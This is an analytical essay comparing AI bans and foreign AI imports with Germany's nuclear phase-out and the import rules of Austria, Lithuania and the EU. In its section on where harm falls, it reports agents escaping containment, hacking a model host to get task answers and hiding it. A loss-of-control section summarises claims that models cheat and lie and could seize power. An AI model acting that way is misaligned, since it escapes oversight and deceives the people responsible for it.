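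0.010 × 1.2 × *d* + 5 = 100

which gives *d* ≈ 7,900 km. Frankfurt is about 6,500 km from Northern Virginia, the home of roughly 13% of the world's data-centre capacity. Singapore would be too far from Frankfurt for these services, but not for work that can wait. Qu and colleagues assume that a quarter of AI computing could go anywhere in the world, and that only 5% of all computing, such as the control of robots, has to stay near the user.

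These shares are model inputs, not measurements of what users would accept. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, so the limit may be too strict. Transport would limit a country's AI imports much less than it limits Germany's electricity imports, so leakage should be larger.

### How fast foreign supply can grow

The leakage rate for nuclear generation was low mainly because foreign reactors had little output to spare and new ones take many years to build. AI providers can add capacity much faster. A large data centre takes one to two years to bring into service, according to Qu and colleagues, while a new transmission line takes four to eight. In Johor, the grid company cut the wait for a connection to one year, down from three to four, according to Fulcrum.

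Growth is not always that quick. Fitch reported that only 0.7% of the space for rent in Johor's data centres was vacant. Developers in Northern Virginia wait five to seven years for a grid connection, and Qu and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of planned capacity worldwide is at risk of such delays. Chips can also run short, and Lancieri and colleagues point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the processors used to train large models.

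The country hosting the data centres may also start to restrict them. In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister said his government had for almost two years restricted new data centres unrelated to AI, to protect the power grid and water supply. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) adds that projects with benefits for AI would still get approval more easily. This exception would let a country that had banned AI at home keep buying it from Malaysia.

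Data centres abroad could take on some of the banned work straight away, even if they were full. Unlike a reactor, which can only produce nuclear power, most AI servers can run many kinds of model. After a ban, domestic servers could therefore take over permitted work from foreign data centres, freeing servers there for the banned models. Domestic owners could also sell their chips abroad. How much of this would happen depends on contracts and on how well the hardware suits the other work.

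Leakage might be modest in the first months after a sudden ban, when foreign providers would have to ration capacity or raise prices. After a few years it should be larger than it was with Germany's nuclear phase-out, because the banned activity itself can expand abroad.

### Mixed current and logged requests

Nobody can say which power plant supplied a German kettle, so every estimate of Germany's nuclear imports rests on an assumed rule.

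An AI request goes to a particular company's servers, which normally record which account sent it, when, and which model answered. With these records, a government could count its country's imports of a banned class of AI far more exactly than Germany can count its imports of nuclear electricity. However, a foreign provider may send a request to whichever data centre has room, so the user does not know which country the answer came from. A domestic company may also build a product on a foreign model without telling its customers. The foreign provider holds the best records, and the importing country's ordinary inspections do not reach them.

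Better records would let buyers avoid banned models they object to, but would not by themselves reduce leakage, because buying from abroad would remain legal under a production ban. A hospital could exclude the models by contract and check whether its supplier complied, whereas a German hospital on the public grid cannot exclude French nuclear power from its supply. Leakage should therefore be slightly smaller than in Germany, but only if a good number of buyers care.

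### Copying a model

A power plant has to generate each imported terawatt-hour, and consumers use it up. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Lancieri and colleagues see this as a general feature of digital products, and one reason their makers can move out of a regulator's reach more cheaply than a car maker could.

Because AI models can be copied, foreign supply can grow even when the developer is in the country with the ban. After a ban on serving a model domestically, the developer could copy it to a rented data centre abroad and keep serving the same customers, whereas the owners of the Isar 2 nuclear plant could not move their reactor to France.

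Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any foreign company with suitable hardware can serve it without the developer's involvement. Users therefore do not depend on one supplier's willingness to sell to them. This suggests that a national AI ban would cause more leakage, meaning a shift to foreign supply, than Germany's nuclear phase-out did.

Open-weight models would also make a ban harder to enforce at home. A company could download a banned model and secretly run it on its own servers. This would undermine the ban, though it would not count as leakage because the activity would stay in the country. Germany's nuclear phase-out did not have this problem because a nuclear power station is too conspicuous to run in secret.

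A ban on training would also have to either allow or forbid fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a specific task. Few companies can afford to build a large general model, but Lancieri and colleagues write that tens of thousands build fine-tuned ones. If a law forbade only the original training, these companies could download a foreign model and adapt it at home. If it forbade fine-tuning too, they could buy the finished product from abroad.

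### An invented example of AI leakage

The numbers in this example are invented. A country uses 100 units of a class of AI each year, 60 supplied by domestic servers and 40 by foreign ones. The country then bans domestic servers from supplying this class of AI but still allows people to use it, and foreign supply rises by 50 units.

| Source | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
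| Domestic servers | 60 units | 0 units | −60 units |
| Foreign servers | 40 units | 90 units | +50 units |
| Total use | 100 units | 90 units | −10 units |

The leakage rate is 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. For the German closures of 2011 to 2017, the rate for nuclear generation was at most about 19%. These two rates are the right ones to compare, because both count only the banned activity. (The 45% found for the last three reactors covers electricity of every kind.)

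The assumed rise of 50 units is high, but there is good reason to expect a high figure. German coal plants could replace the reactors because consumers can use electricity from either source equally well, but a country that banned the most capable AI models would have only weaker ones to offer from domestic servers. Anyone who needed the stronger models would have to buy access abroad, which this kind of ban would allow. If the permitted models were nearly as good, more users would stay with domestic suppliers and leakage would be lower.

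Other assumptions give different results. If foreign data centres were full and could supply only 15 more units in the first year, the leakage rate would be 25%, not far above the German figure. If 5% of the domestic computing had to stay near its users, as Qu and colleagues assume for computing in general, at most 57 of the 60 units could move abroad, so the rate could not exceed 95%.

Lancieri and colleagues offer some evidence for a lower figure. They write that companies, including digital ones, do not always move production when a country passes a new rule, partly because they expect the government to extend the rule to services from abroad. That expectation would do little to limit leakage under a German-style ban, because the government would have chosen to leave foreign services legal.

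## What imports do to the reasons for an AI ban

Imports would weaken the case for a national AI ban more than they weaken the case for Germany's phase-out. The danger of nuclear power stays at the reactor when the electricity is exported, but much of the harm people fear from AI arises where it is used, so a country that imports AI services also imports that harm. A ban on producing AI would still spare people the noise and power demand of data centres, but it would do much less to prevent fraud or job loss. At best, it would delay the danger that people lose control of a very powerful system.

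### Where the harm falls

Electricity from a French reactor is as harmless to German users as electricity from a Norwegian dam, but AI output can itself do harm. Suppose a criminal uses a voice-cloning service to imitate a pensioner's grandson and ask her for money. She loses the same amount whether the servers are in her own country or abroad, so a ban on domestic servers doesn't protect her if the criminal switches to foreign ones.

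Some AI accidents start with the developer, before anyone buys the AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. A country could suffer a similar attack without importing any AI.

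Such an accident resembles a reactor accident because it starts at a particular site, but an attack over the internet doesn't weaken with distance as fallout does. Germany had only about 4% of the world's reactors in the simulation by Lelieveld and colleagues, yet switching them off roughly halved the country's expected fallout. If a country hosted 4% of the world's AI development and all developers were equally careful, closing its own sites would remove only about 4% of this danger.

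Imports also matter little when the user and the victim live in different countries. A criminal abroad can use a foreign service to defraud people in a country that buys no AI.

### Fraud, job loss and dependence

A ban meant to protect people from the effects of using AI makes sense if the harm outweighs the benefits and the ban reduces use. Imports make that reduction smaller. In the earlier invented example, total use fell only from 100 units to 90. If foreign services are as harmful as domestic ones, the ban prevents a tenth of the harm.

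A bookkeeper loses her job whether her employer replaces her with a foreign AI service or a domestic one, and the ban has also closed some of the companies that might have hired her. Even stopping all imports of AI services would not protect every job, since foreign firms that use AI could undersell domestic firms that can't. If imports continued, people who no longer write or calculate for themselves would depend on AI as much as before, and they would also depend on a foreign company.

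A defender of the ban could reply that even a small rise in price or inconvenience discourages some of the worst uses. Criminals who send millions of messages for a tiny return on each may stop if each message costs more, but a criminal who takes thousands of euros from one pensioner will pay the higher price. A tax on all use, foreign and domestic, would also raise the price without favouring foreign suppliers.

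### The same ban in two countries

The break-even condition from the nuclear case also applies here. A ban reduces total hazard if the leakage rate is below *h* / *f*, where *h* is the hazard per unit of the domestic service and *f* is the hazard per unit of the foreign one.

The two countries in the table are invented. As in that example, each ban stops domestic servers from supplying 60 units and foreign servers supply 50 more, so the leakage rate is 83%. Country A's domestic providers are small firms with few safeguards, and its foreign providers are more careful. In country B it is the other way round.

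| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per domestic unit | 3 | 2 |
| Hazard per foreign unit | 2 | 3 |
| Break-even leakage rate | 150% | 67% |
| Hazard removed at home | 180 | 120 |
| Hazard from 50 more foreign units | 100 | 150 |
| Change in total hazard | −80 | +30 |
| Change if foreign supply rises by only 15 units | −150 | −75 |

The ban works in country A, but in country B it works at first and then backfires. While foreign data centres are full and can supply only 15 more units, total hazard in B falls by 75, so a government that reviewed the ban after a year would conclude that it was a success. Hazard rises above its old level only once the extra foreign supply passes 40 units.

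A country worried enough about AI to ban it probably already supervises its own providers closely, which would make it more like country B. But a country without large developers may have many small firms running open-weight models without filters, as in country A.

Counting only domestic harm strengthens the case for Germany's phase-out, because most foreign reactors are further from Germans than their own were, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a ban in country B, where residents use the imported AI themselves and bear the whole hazard of those 50 units. Germany also had a large margin for error because so little nuclear generation moved abroad. When 83% moves abroad, as in country B, a fairly small difference in safety between domestic and imported AI determines whether the ban reduces harm.

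### The burden of data centres

People who live near a data centre may have to put up with noise, pylons, heavy water use and higher electricity bills. If they want a ban for these reasons, imports don't weaken their case, because they would get what they asked for even if the leakage rate were 100%.

The burden shifts to other people, such as those in Johor who now live with many of the data centres that Singapore did not build. Some of it can also return through the electricity market. If a data centre moves from Germany to the Netherlands, its demand still enters the same European auction, so it can still raise German prices whenever the lines between the two zones have spare capacity.

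A bill in the US Congress has some local aims and others that a ban on building serves less well. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, those laws would have to limit the effect on the climate and on utility bills, prevent job losses and share the wealth that AI companies create. If Americans bought their AI from Canada instead, a halt to building would still help with utility bills, but it would not save the jobs.

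The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so this could reduce leakage considerably, though few other countries could do the same.

### Refusing to take part

Some people object to AI because of how companies make it, whatever its effects on users. Francesca Bria, in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, mentions Kenyan workers who earn very little labelling content for ChatGPT, and Congolese children who mine cobalt for data-centre batteries. If a country bans domestic AI because it wants no part in this, buying the same services from abroad defeats the purpose.

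Both defences of Germany's nuclear imports are weaker for imported AI. The first is that French reactors would mostly run anyway, but a foreign AI provider uses computing power to answer each request and needs more servers as demand grows. The second is that a German buyer in the electricity auction doesn't choose a nuclear plant, whereas an AI customer usually chooses a provider, although a domestic product may contain an undisclosed foreign model.

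The best answer is that a state is responsible for what it hosts and licenses, while citizens are responsible for what they buy. Germany's law works this way, and the position is coherent. But ministries, schools and public hospitals also buy AI, and the state is responsible for those purchases. To be consistent, a state that bans AI services would have to stop buying them itself.

### Loss of control

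The most far-reaching reason for a ban is that a future AI system might escape human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a worldwide halt. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

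Their argument begins with how developers train models. An automated process sets billions or trillions of parameters, and no engineer can tell from them why a model acts as it does, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Much more capable systems with the wrong goals could take power from humanity permanently, and might kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task.

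If this is right, it hardly matters where the system is. The danger arises if "anyone, anywhere" builds it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it. A national ban helps only if it prevents or delays superintelligence worldwide. Banning imports as well would not change this, because foreign developers could carry on without that country's customers.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A pause by a country with no leading developer would cause almost no delay.

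The best reply applies only to the leading country. A rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader stopped, and would then have to advance without the leader's considerable help. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, write that Chinese developers have used public access to American models to make nearly as strong versions of their own. An American halt could therefore slow China too, though nobody knows by how much.

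A ban on serving models is wrong for this purpose, because it lets developers keep training stronger models at home. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks.

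Their bill would also cover systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The magazine objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people now use, because its sponsors say today's models can automate research. The ban on funding still addresses a real problem, because money from one country can advance development in another.

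### What import payments pay for

A foreign developer that gains customers because of a ban can spend some of the extra revenue, after paying for computing, on training a stronger model. This effect was small for nuclear power because foreign reactor owners gained little from higher prices compared with the cost of extending a reactor's life. AI developers can spend new revenue much faster than reactor owners could.

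But the domestic providers were also earning money before the ban and may have spent it in the same way. The ban's effect on investment depends on whether it moves money to companies that invest a larger share of it in stronger models. Suppose each unit in the invented example costs €1 million, so domestic providers lose €60 million in sales and foreign providers gain €50 million. Suppose also that the foreign providers spend half their revenue on stronger models.

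| | Domestic providers develop leading models | Domestic providers only run other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue they spend on stronger models | 50% | 10% |
| Spending that ends at home | €30 million | €6 million |
| Spending added abroad | €25 million | €25 million |
| Change in total spending | −€5 million | +€19 million |

A ban in the country with leading developers slightly reduces investment in stronger models, despite high leakage. In the other country, a ban meant to hold back dangerous AI ends up funding it.

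The break-even condition can include this effect. Let *a* be the future hazard that the revenue from one domestic unit finances, and *b* the same for a foreign unit. The leakage rate then has to stay below

(*h* + *a*) / (*f* + *b*)

Country A's ban looked safe because its break-even rate was 150%. If its own firms only run other companies' models, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.5, the break-even rate falls to 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or 78%, below the leakage rate of 83%. The ban then raises total hazard by 15 units instead of reducing it by 80.

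There seems to be no published estimate of *b*. It may be close to zero for a small country, since developers raise much of their money from investors who care about worldwide sales. Domestic firms may also have been paying licence fees to the foreign developers before the ban, in which case it redirects less money. A ban across the European Union would matter more. MIRI raises the related concern that companies outside a halt stand to make huge profits by pushing close to superintelligence, and that careless companies can undercut careful ones on price.

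### Acting alone and leading others towards a treaty

Few advocates of a halt think that one country's ban would be enough. They disagree about whether it would be a useful first step.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) says that individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" pause the training of the most powerful models immediately, without waiting for others. It adds that no country can be expected to keep this up for long if others don't join. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A country that develops AI gets large benefits, while the whole world shares the risk.

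Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, another campaign group, think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence even if no others do, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the state that hosts it. But they call a national ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", since armies, scientists and ordinary companies need the computing too. They also doubt it would work, because developers could build in the United Arab Emirates or China, or get more out of the data centres they already have. For example, training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, may have cost about $43,000 originally and now costs about $73. ControlAI would prefer an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. VTDigger (2026) reports that American critics in both parties have also said a data-centre moratorium would disarm the country.

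MIRI considers a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", but doesn't think every country has to join. A coalition that includes the United States and China could hold back the rest by controlling the supply of chips.

A country might still pass a ban in the hope of bringing such a treaty closer. This assumes that other governments can be persuaded and that they will take a country more seriously if it has acted first. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that any government that understood the threat would want to join a treaty out of fear for its own people's lives.

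Imports make that message harder to believe. If a government warns that a technology could kill everyone while its companies pay the developers building it, others may reasonably doubt that the warning is sincere. The government's interests also change, because a treaty that stopped the foreign services would deprive its own economy of them. The more the country imports, the more it has to lose if its diplomacy succeeds. Germany could call for a European nuclear phase-out without this problem because it had enough other power plants to supply itself.

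A country can avoid much of this by banning only what it wants the treaty to ban. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would halt training above a certain scale but let people keep using current AI. A government could ban developing superintelligence at home and keep buying today's chatbots without contradicting itself.

Smaller countries may also have influence that doesn't depend on a ban. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that middle powers such as Australia can't enforce a pause, but can bring rivals together and draft standards that neither would propose to the other. A domestic ban might make them more credible in that role.

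### Bratton and Bria on Europe's caution

In 2025 the magazine *Noema* published two essays that disagree about why Europe depends on foreign AI. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, compares Europe's wariness of AI with Germany's retreat from nuclear power. He argues that critics in universities and the arts made both technologies seem too dangerous to build. He thinks Germany ended up with more pollution and more dependence on Russian oil and gas, and that the EU "has AI regulation but not much AI to regulate" and relies on American and Chinese platforms.

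He is right that the phase-out did harm through coal, but he overstates how much. He puts coal-related deaths in Germany at about 5,500 a year and, using an estimate of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, equates the effect of the phase-out with 1.25 Chernobyls annually. That would make the phase-out responsible for nearly all of Germany's coal deaths. The higher of the two estimates by Jarvis and colleagues is 1,100 deaths a year, about a quarter of the Chernobyl figure. The closures after 2017 may have caused more deaths.

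Bratton's comparison with France has a similar flaw. He notes that German electricity produces seven times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as French electricity, and that France gets about 70% of its power from reactors. Germany got less than a quarter of its power from reactors even before Fukushima. Much of the gap between the two countries therefore existed before the closures that followed.

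The evidence that the phase-out made Germany dependent on Russia is weaker still. Gas and oil plants replaced only about a sixth of the nuclear output lost up to 2017, and Germany used most of its gas for heating and industry. The last reactors did help hold down electricity prices during the gas crisis. Bratton's description of the closures as "Green Party-led" leaves out Merkel's coalition, which passed the 2011 law when the Greens were not in government.

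The German case is also an imperfect comparison for an AI ban. Germany's main loss came from coal smoke, a different domestic hazard that replaced nuclear risk, whereas a country that banned AI and imported it would get the same hazard back from abroad. Germany also has idle plants to fall back on, but a country without advanced models of its own would have nothing comparable to switch on. Bratton's warning about dependence therefore applies better to AI than to German electricity, the example he uses to support it.

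Bria, an economist who started the EuroStack project for European digital infrastructure, rejects Bratton's explanation. She blames decades of austerity, the lack of an industrial policy and weak enforcement of Europe's existing rules. She argues that American technology companies grew with huge public support while European governments were told to leave technology to the market. Bratton wants Europe to concentrate on spreading the use of AI, not only on building infrastructure. Bria calls this "the efficient distribution of dependency", because Washington, Silicon Valley or Beijing would still decide what the systems do. Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* adds that Bratton blames intellectuals and artists for Europe's position without mentioning Nvidia, which has far more money and political power.

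In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, *Noema*'s editor, Nathan Gardels, thinks both are partly right. Neither essay shows how much AI Europe would have built with fewer critics or more public money. But the EU has regulated AI without banning it, so Europe's present dependence can't be the result of a ban.

A ban might change little for some suppliers. By Bria's count, only 4% of the world's cloud infrastructure is European-owned. Many European customers already send their requests to American companies, which could answer them from data centres in another country the day after a ban took effect.

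## Extending a ban to imports

A country could close that route by banning foreign services as well as domestic ones. Its conduct would then match its principles, and less of the banned activity would move abroad. Among European countries that rejected nuclear power, or one particular nuclear plant, Italy imported the electricity, Austria made its suppliers account for it on paper, and Lithuania blocked it, though some still arrived through Latvia. The EU's AI rules already go further than German nuclear law, because they forbid a few practices wherever the system runs.

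### Italy after the 1987 referendum

Italians voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. Two concerned the siting of plants and the payments to towns that hosted them. The third concerned a law that allowed Enel, the state electricity company, to take part in nuclear plants abroad. Large majorities voted to repeal all three rules. Although no question asked whether to close Italy's reactors, the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general, and the last two reactors, Caorso and Trino, closed permanently in 1990.

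The third vote went further than German law by stopping Enel from investing in foreign reactors. But Enel could still buy electricity from them, and Italy became one of Europe's largest net importers of electricity. Its net imports were about 51 TWh in 2024, roughly a sixth of demand. Much of that came from France, either directly or through Switzerland. Parliament later lifted the restriction on investment, and in 2006 Enel bought control of Slovakia's main power company, which runs reactors. Voters again rejected new reactors in Italy in 2011.

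### Austria's import ban of the early 2000s

Austria's only nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, was ready to start when 50.5% of voters rejected it in November 1978. Parliament banned nuclear generation a month later and added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

Unlike Germany, Austria also tried to keep out foreign nuclear electricity. *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2003/10/2* (2003), a ruling by Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof, describes how it did so. The Electricity Act made it unlawful to buy electricity from a non-EU country if any of that country's plants fell short of the state of the art or endangered life in Austria, or if the country could not prove that it disposed of the waste properly. The market regulator, a limited company now called E-Control, had to list the countries concerned. In December 2001 it removed Slovakia, Slovenia and Hungary from the list but kept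 the Czech Republic.

The ban covered whole countries, so it shut out Czech coal power along with Czech nuclear power. The government defended this as a way to influence the exporting country's mix of power plants. The economics minister was more open about the diplomacy, pointing out that the other three countries had settled the energy chapter of their EU accession talks, while Austria wanted to return to the subject with the Czechs.

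That reasoning helped to get the list struck down. In October 2003 the court held that refusing a whole country's electricity was a measure of foreign policy, which the state could not delegate to a limited company. The court did not decide whether the ban broke EU law, although the European Commission had sent Austria a warning letter that April. All four countries joined the EU in May 2004, so a ban on electricity from outside the EU could no longer apply to them.

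### Guarantees of origin

Austria now relies on labels backed by guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is an electronic certificate that a power plant's owner receives for each megawatt-hour the plant generates and can sell separately from the electricity. A supplier that wants to label a megawatt-hour as hydropower buys a certificate from a dam's owner and cancels it, so that nobody else can use it.

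Since 2001, Austrian electricity suppliers have had to publish the mix of sources for the electricity they sell, along with the resulting carbon dioxide and radioactive waste. They could once label some electricity as being of unknown origin, but since 2015 they have needed a certificate for every megawatt-hour they deliver, according to E-Control's *Austrian electricity disclosure report*.

This need not affect any power plant. For example, an Austrian supplier could buy 100 gigawatt-hours from a Czech reactor, and a Norwegian supplier could buy the same amount from a Norwegian dam, each with the matching certificates. The two suppliers could then swap certificates, with the Austrian paying a little extra.

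| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the Czech reactor | 100 GWh | 100 GWh |
| Output of the Norwegian dam | 100 GWh | 100 GWh |
| Austrian supplier's label | 100% nuclear | 100% hydropower |
| Norwegian supplier's label | 100% hydropower | 100% nuclear |

Both plants run as before, and the electricity flows along the same lines. Generation and use don't have to coincide either. Suppliers settle their labels once a year, so a certificate for electricity generated in June can cover electricity used in January.

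Certificates would change which plants run if their price led someone to build a dam or close a reactor. But a €1 certificate would add only about 1% to what a plant earns at Austria's average 2025 wholesale price of around €100 per megawatt-hour. A shortage of certificates could raise their price enough to affect such decisions.

Real labels show the same pattern as the example. In 2022, 37.16% of the certificates behind Austrian labels were foreign, and 16.01% came from Norway, which has no power line to Austria. The labelled share of renewables and the share in the energy statistics differ by about ten percentage points, and E-Control's *Strom- und Gaskennzeichnungsbericht 2023* (2023) attributes most of this gap to foreign certificates. German suppliers also use foreign certificates. In Stadtwerke Münster's *Kennzeichnung der Stromlieferung ab 01.07.2025* (2025), 61% of all certificates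 came from Norway.

The Austrian rule does not forbid nuclear electricity either. The 2022 labels were the first to include any, at 0.02% of the total. Nearly all suppliers avoided it, but Enstroga labelled 73.79% of its electricity as nuclear, using Finnish certificates. Several other suppliers labelled most of their electricity as fossil, using certificates mainly from the Netherlands. Renewable certificates had become expensive, and E-Control noted that suppliers of cheap electricity were looking for alternatives.

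Flow tracing gives very different results from the labels. According to Electricity Maps, nuclear power supplied 3.9% of the electricity Austria used in 2024 and 6.2% in 2025. The 2025 share is higher than Germany's 3.9%, although Austria has banned nuclear generation since 1978. The rise reflects a change in electricity trade more than a change in policy. Austria's grid operator, APG (2026), recorded net exports of 4.7 TWh in 2024, helped by strong output from river power plants, and net imports of 5.4 TWh in 2025. Much of the extra electricity came from the Czech Republic and Germany.

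The campaign group atomstopp complained that the 2015 rule ended only sales of nuclear electricity to final customers, while more of it would go into pumped storage, which pumps water uphill and releases it later to generate power. The current law, in force since December 2025, addresses this in the accounting by requiring certificates for electricity that passes through storage. It also requires suppliers to state how much of their electricity they bought together with its certificates, according to JUSLINE's *§ 86 ElWG Stromkennzeichnung*. This helps customers spot certificate swaps and choose a supplier that doesn't use them. But even buying electricity and certificates together changes the physical mix in the grid only if it affects which plants are built or run.

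### Lithuania and the Astravets plant

Belarus built the Astravets nuclear plant, with Russian reactors, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. In April 2017 Lithuania's parliament passed a law restricting electricity imports from unsafe nuclear plants outside the EU, with 87 votes in favour and one abstention. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania passes bill to restrict imports from Belarus' Astravyets, other unsafe N-plants* lists the law's criteria, including breaches of safety rules and international agreements, and a threat to Lithuania from the plant's location or technology. A second law, in June, declared Astravets a risk to national security, the environment and public health, according to FAOLEX's *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymas dėl branduolinės elektrinės, statomos Baltarusijos Respublikoje, Astravo rajone* (2017).

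Belarus connected the Astravyets nuclear plant to its grid on 3 November 2020. Pakėnienė (2020) reported in *Lithuania blocks electricity trade with Belarus as Astravyets nuclear plant goes online* that Litgrid, the Lithuanian grid operator, noticed at 11:06 and cut the capacity for buying electricity from Belarus to zero at 11:38, stopping direct trade that day.

The lines stayed in use, however, because the Baltic states still shared a grid with Russia and Belarus. Some Belarusian electricity reached Lithuania through Latvia, which imported it as Russian, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania takes steps to control power links with Belarus*. Latvia and Estonia had agreed on a method for calculating how much electricity Latvia could buy from Russia. The result depended on how much the lines from Belarus to Lithuania could carry, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so their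 capacity allowed Lithuania's neighbours to buy more even though Lithuania had refused to buy over those lines itself.

Prime Minister Ingrida Šimonytė said that by letting this electricity into the Baltic market, "we are financing development of the nuclear power plant in Belarus", according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Government commission endorses methodology principles for trade in electricity with third countries*. Her government proposed a new method for this trade to Latvia and Estonia. In September 2021 Litgrid also limited the physical transmission capacity from Belarus to 262 MW (PrimePress, *Lithuania cuts cross-border power transmission capacity to 262 MW on Sep 15*, 2021).

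An earlier study compared a ban on selling Belarusian electricity in the market with several ways of switching off or rebuilding power lines. It found that the sales ban was the most effective step Lithuania could take quickly, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Blocking Belarusian nuclear plant electricity 'requires Baltic collaboration'*. Securing that collaboration turned out to be the difficult part. The Baltic states stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid in February 2025.

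Lithuania's refusal to buy electricity from the Astravets plant did not stop Belarus from finishing both reactors. Foreign Minister Linas Linkevičius had argued in 2017 that the new law, together with other countries' reluctance to buy, would "essentially undermine the economic feasibility" of the plant, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Linas Linkevičius*. Lithuania no longer helps to pay for the reactors, but people in Vilnius still live near them.

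The three Baltic states now belong to continental Europe's grid, which includes many reactors. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, lists better use of large plants, including nuclear ones, among the benefits of such connections. Belonging to this grid is consistent with Lithuania's law, which is directed at unsafe plants rather than nuclear power as such. Consistency would be harder for Germany, because a German who rejects nuclear power categorically would have to refuse electricity from every reactor.

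### What EU law allows a member state to refuse

Belarus is outside the EU, but a member state that tried to treat France the same way would have to comply with the rules of the single market. Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets each member state choose between energy sources, which clearly covers a ban on domestic reactors. But EU courts treat electricity as a good, and Article 34 forbids restrictions on imports of goods from other member states. Article 36 allows exceptions, for example to protect health, if they are proportionate and not disguised protectionism.

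Grid operators also have to offer at least 70% of the capacity of their lines for trade between zones. According to E-Control, Austria obtained an exemption for 2026 for technical reasons, such as electricity from other countries' trades looping through its grid. Those reasons would not cover setting the capacity to zero because a neighbour runs reactors.

In *Zusammenfassung der Kurzexpertise*, an opinion published by the Austrian anti-nuclear group Global 2000, the lawyer John (2011) argued that Austria could nevertheless ban imports of nuclear electricity. In her view, a country's right to choose between energy sources is meaningless unless it includes the right to refuse electricity from the sources it rejects. She thought a ban would protect health, because an accident abroad could contaminate Austria, and would not discriminate against foreign producers, because Austria also forbids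 nuclear generation at home. She noted that the prevailing view ruled out a German import ban only while Germany still produced nuclear electricity itself. By that reasoning, Germany's legal position improved when it closed its last reactors in April 2023.

The legal case for an import ban is weakest on proportionality. John concedes that the imported electricity has no special environmental properties and that the danger arises mainly where the plant is. A government would therefore have to show that refusing the electricity makes an accident less likely, which is difficult because most French reactors would run anyway. Because the auction doesn't match buyers with plants, Germany would probably also have to refuse all French electricity, including solar power. No EU court seems to have ruled on such a ban, but a state that introduced one would have a weak case.

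EU law gives member states more room to restrict imports from countries outside the Union. In December 2017 the member states' energy ministers agreed that companies from these countries should follow EU and national laws, including safety and environmental laws, when they sell in the EU's electricity market. The Baltic Course's *EU ministers back Lithuania on trade in electricity from 3rd countries* (2017) reports that Lithuania wanted this because of the Astravets nuclear plant in Belarus.

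### The AI Act and foreign services

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers imports. Article 2 applies it to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the Union. To explain the second rule, the Act's preamble gives the example of a European company that sends data to a contractor abroad, who runs them through an AI system there and sends back only the result. Without the rule, the company could avoid the Act this way. German nuclear law has no equivalent rule, so electricity from nuclear plants abroad can still be imported.

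Article 5 goes beyond setting conditions and forbids some practices outright. The original text lists eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality
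- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public spaces for the police, with narrow exceptions

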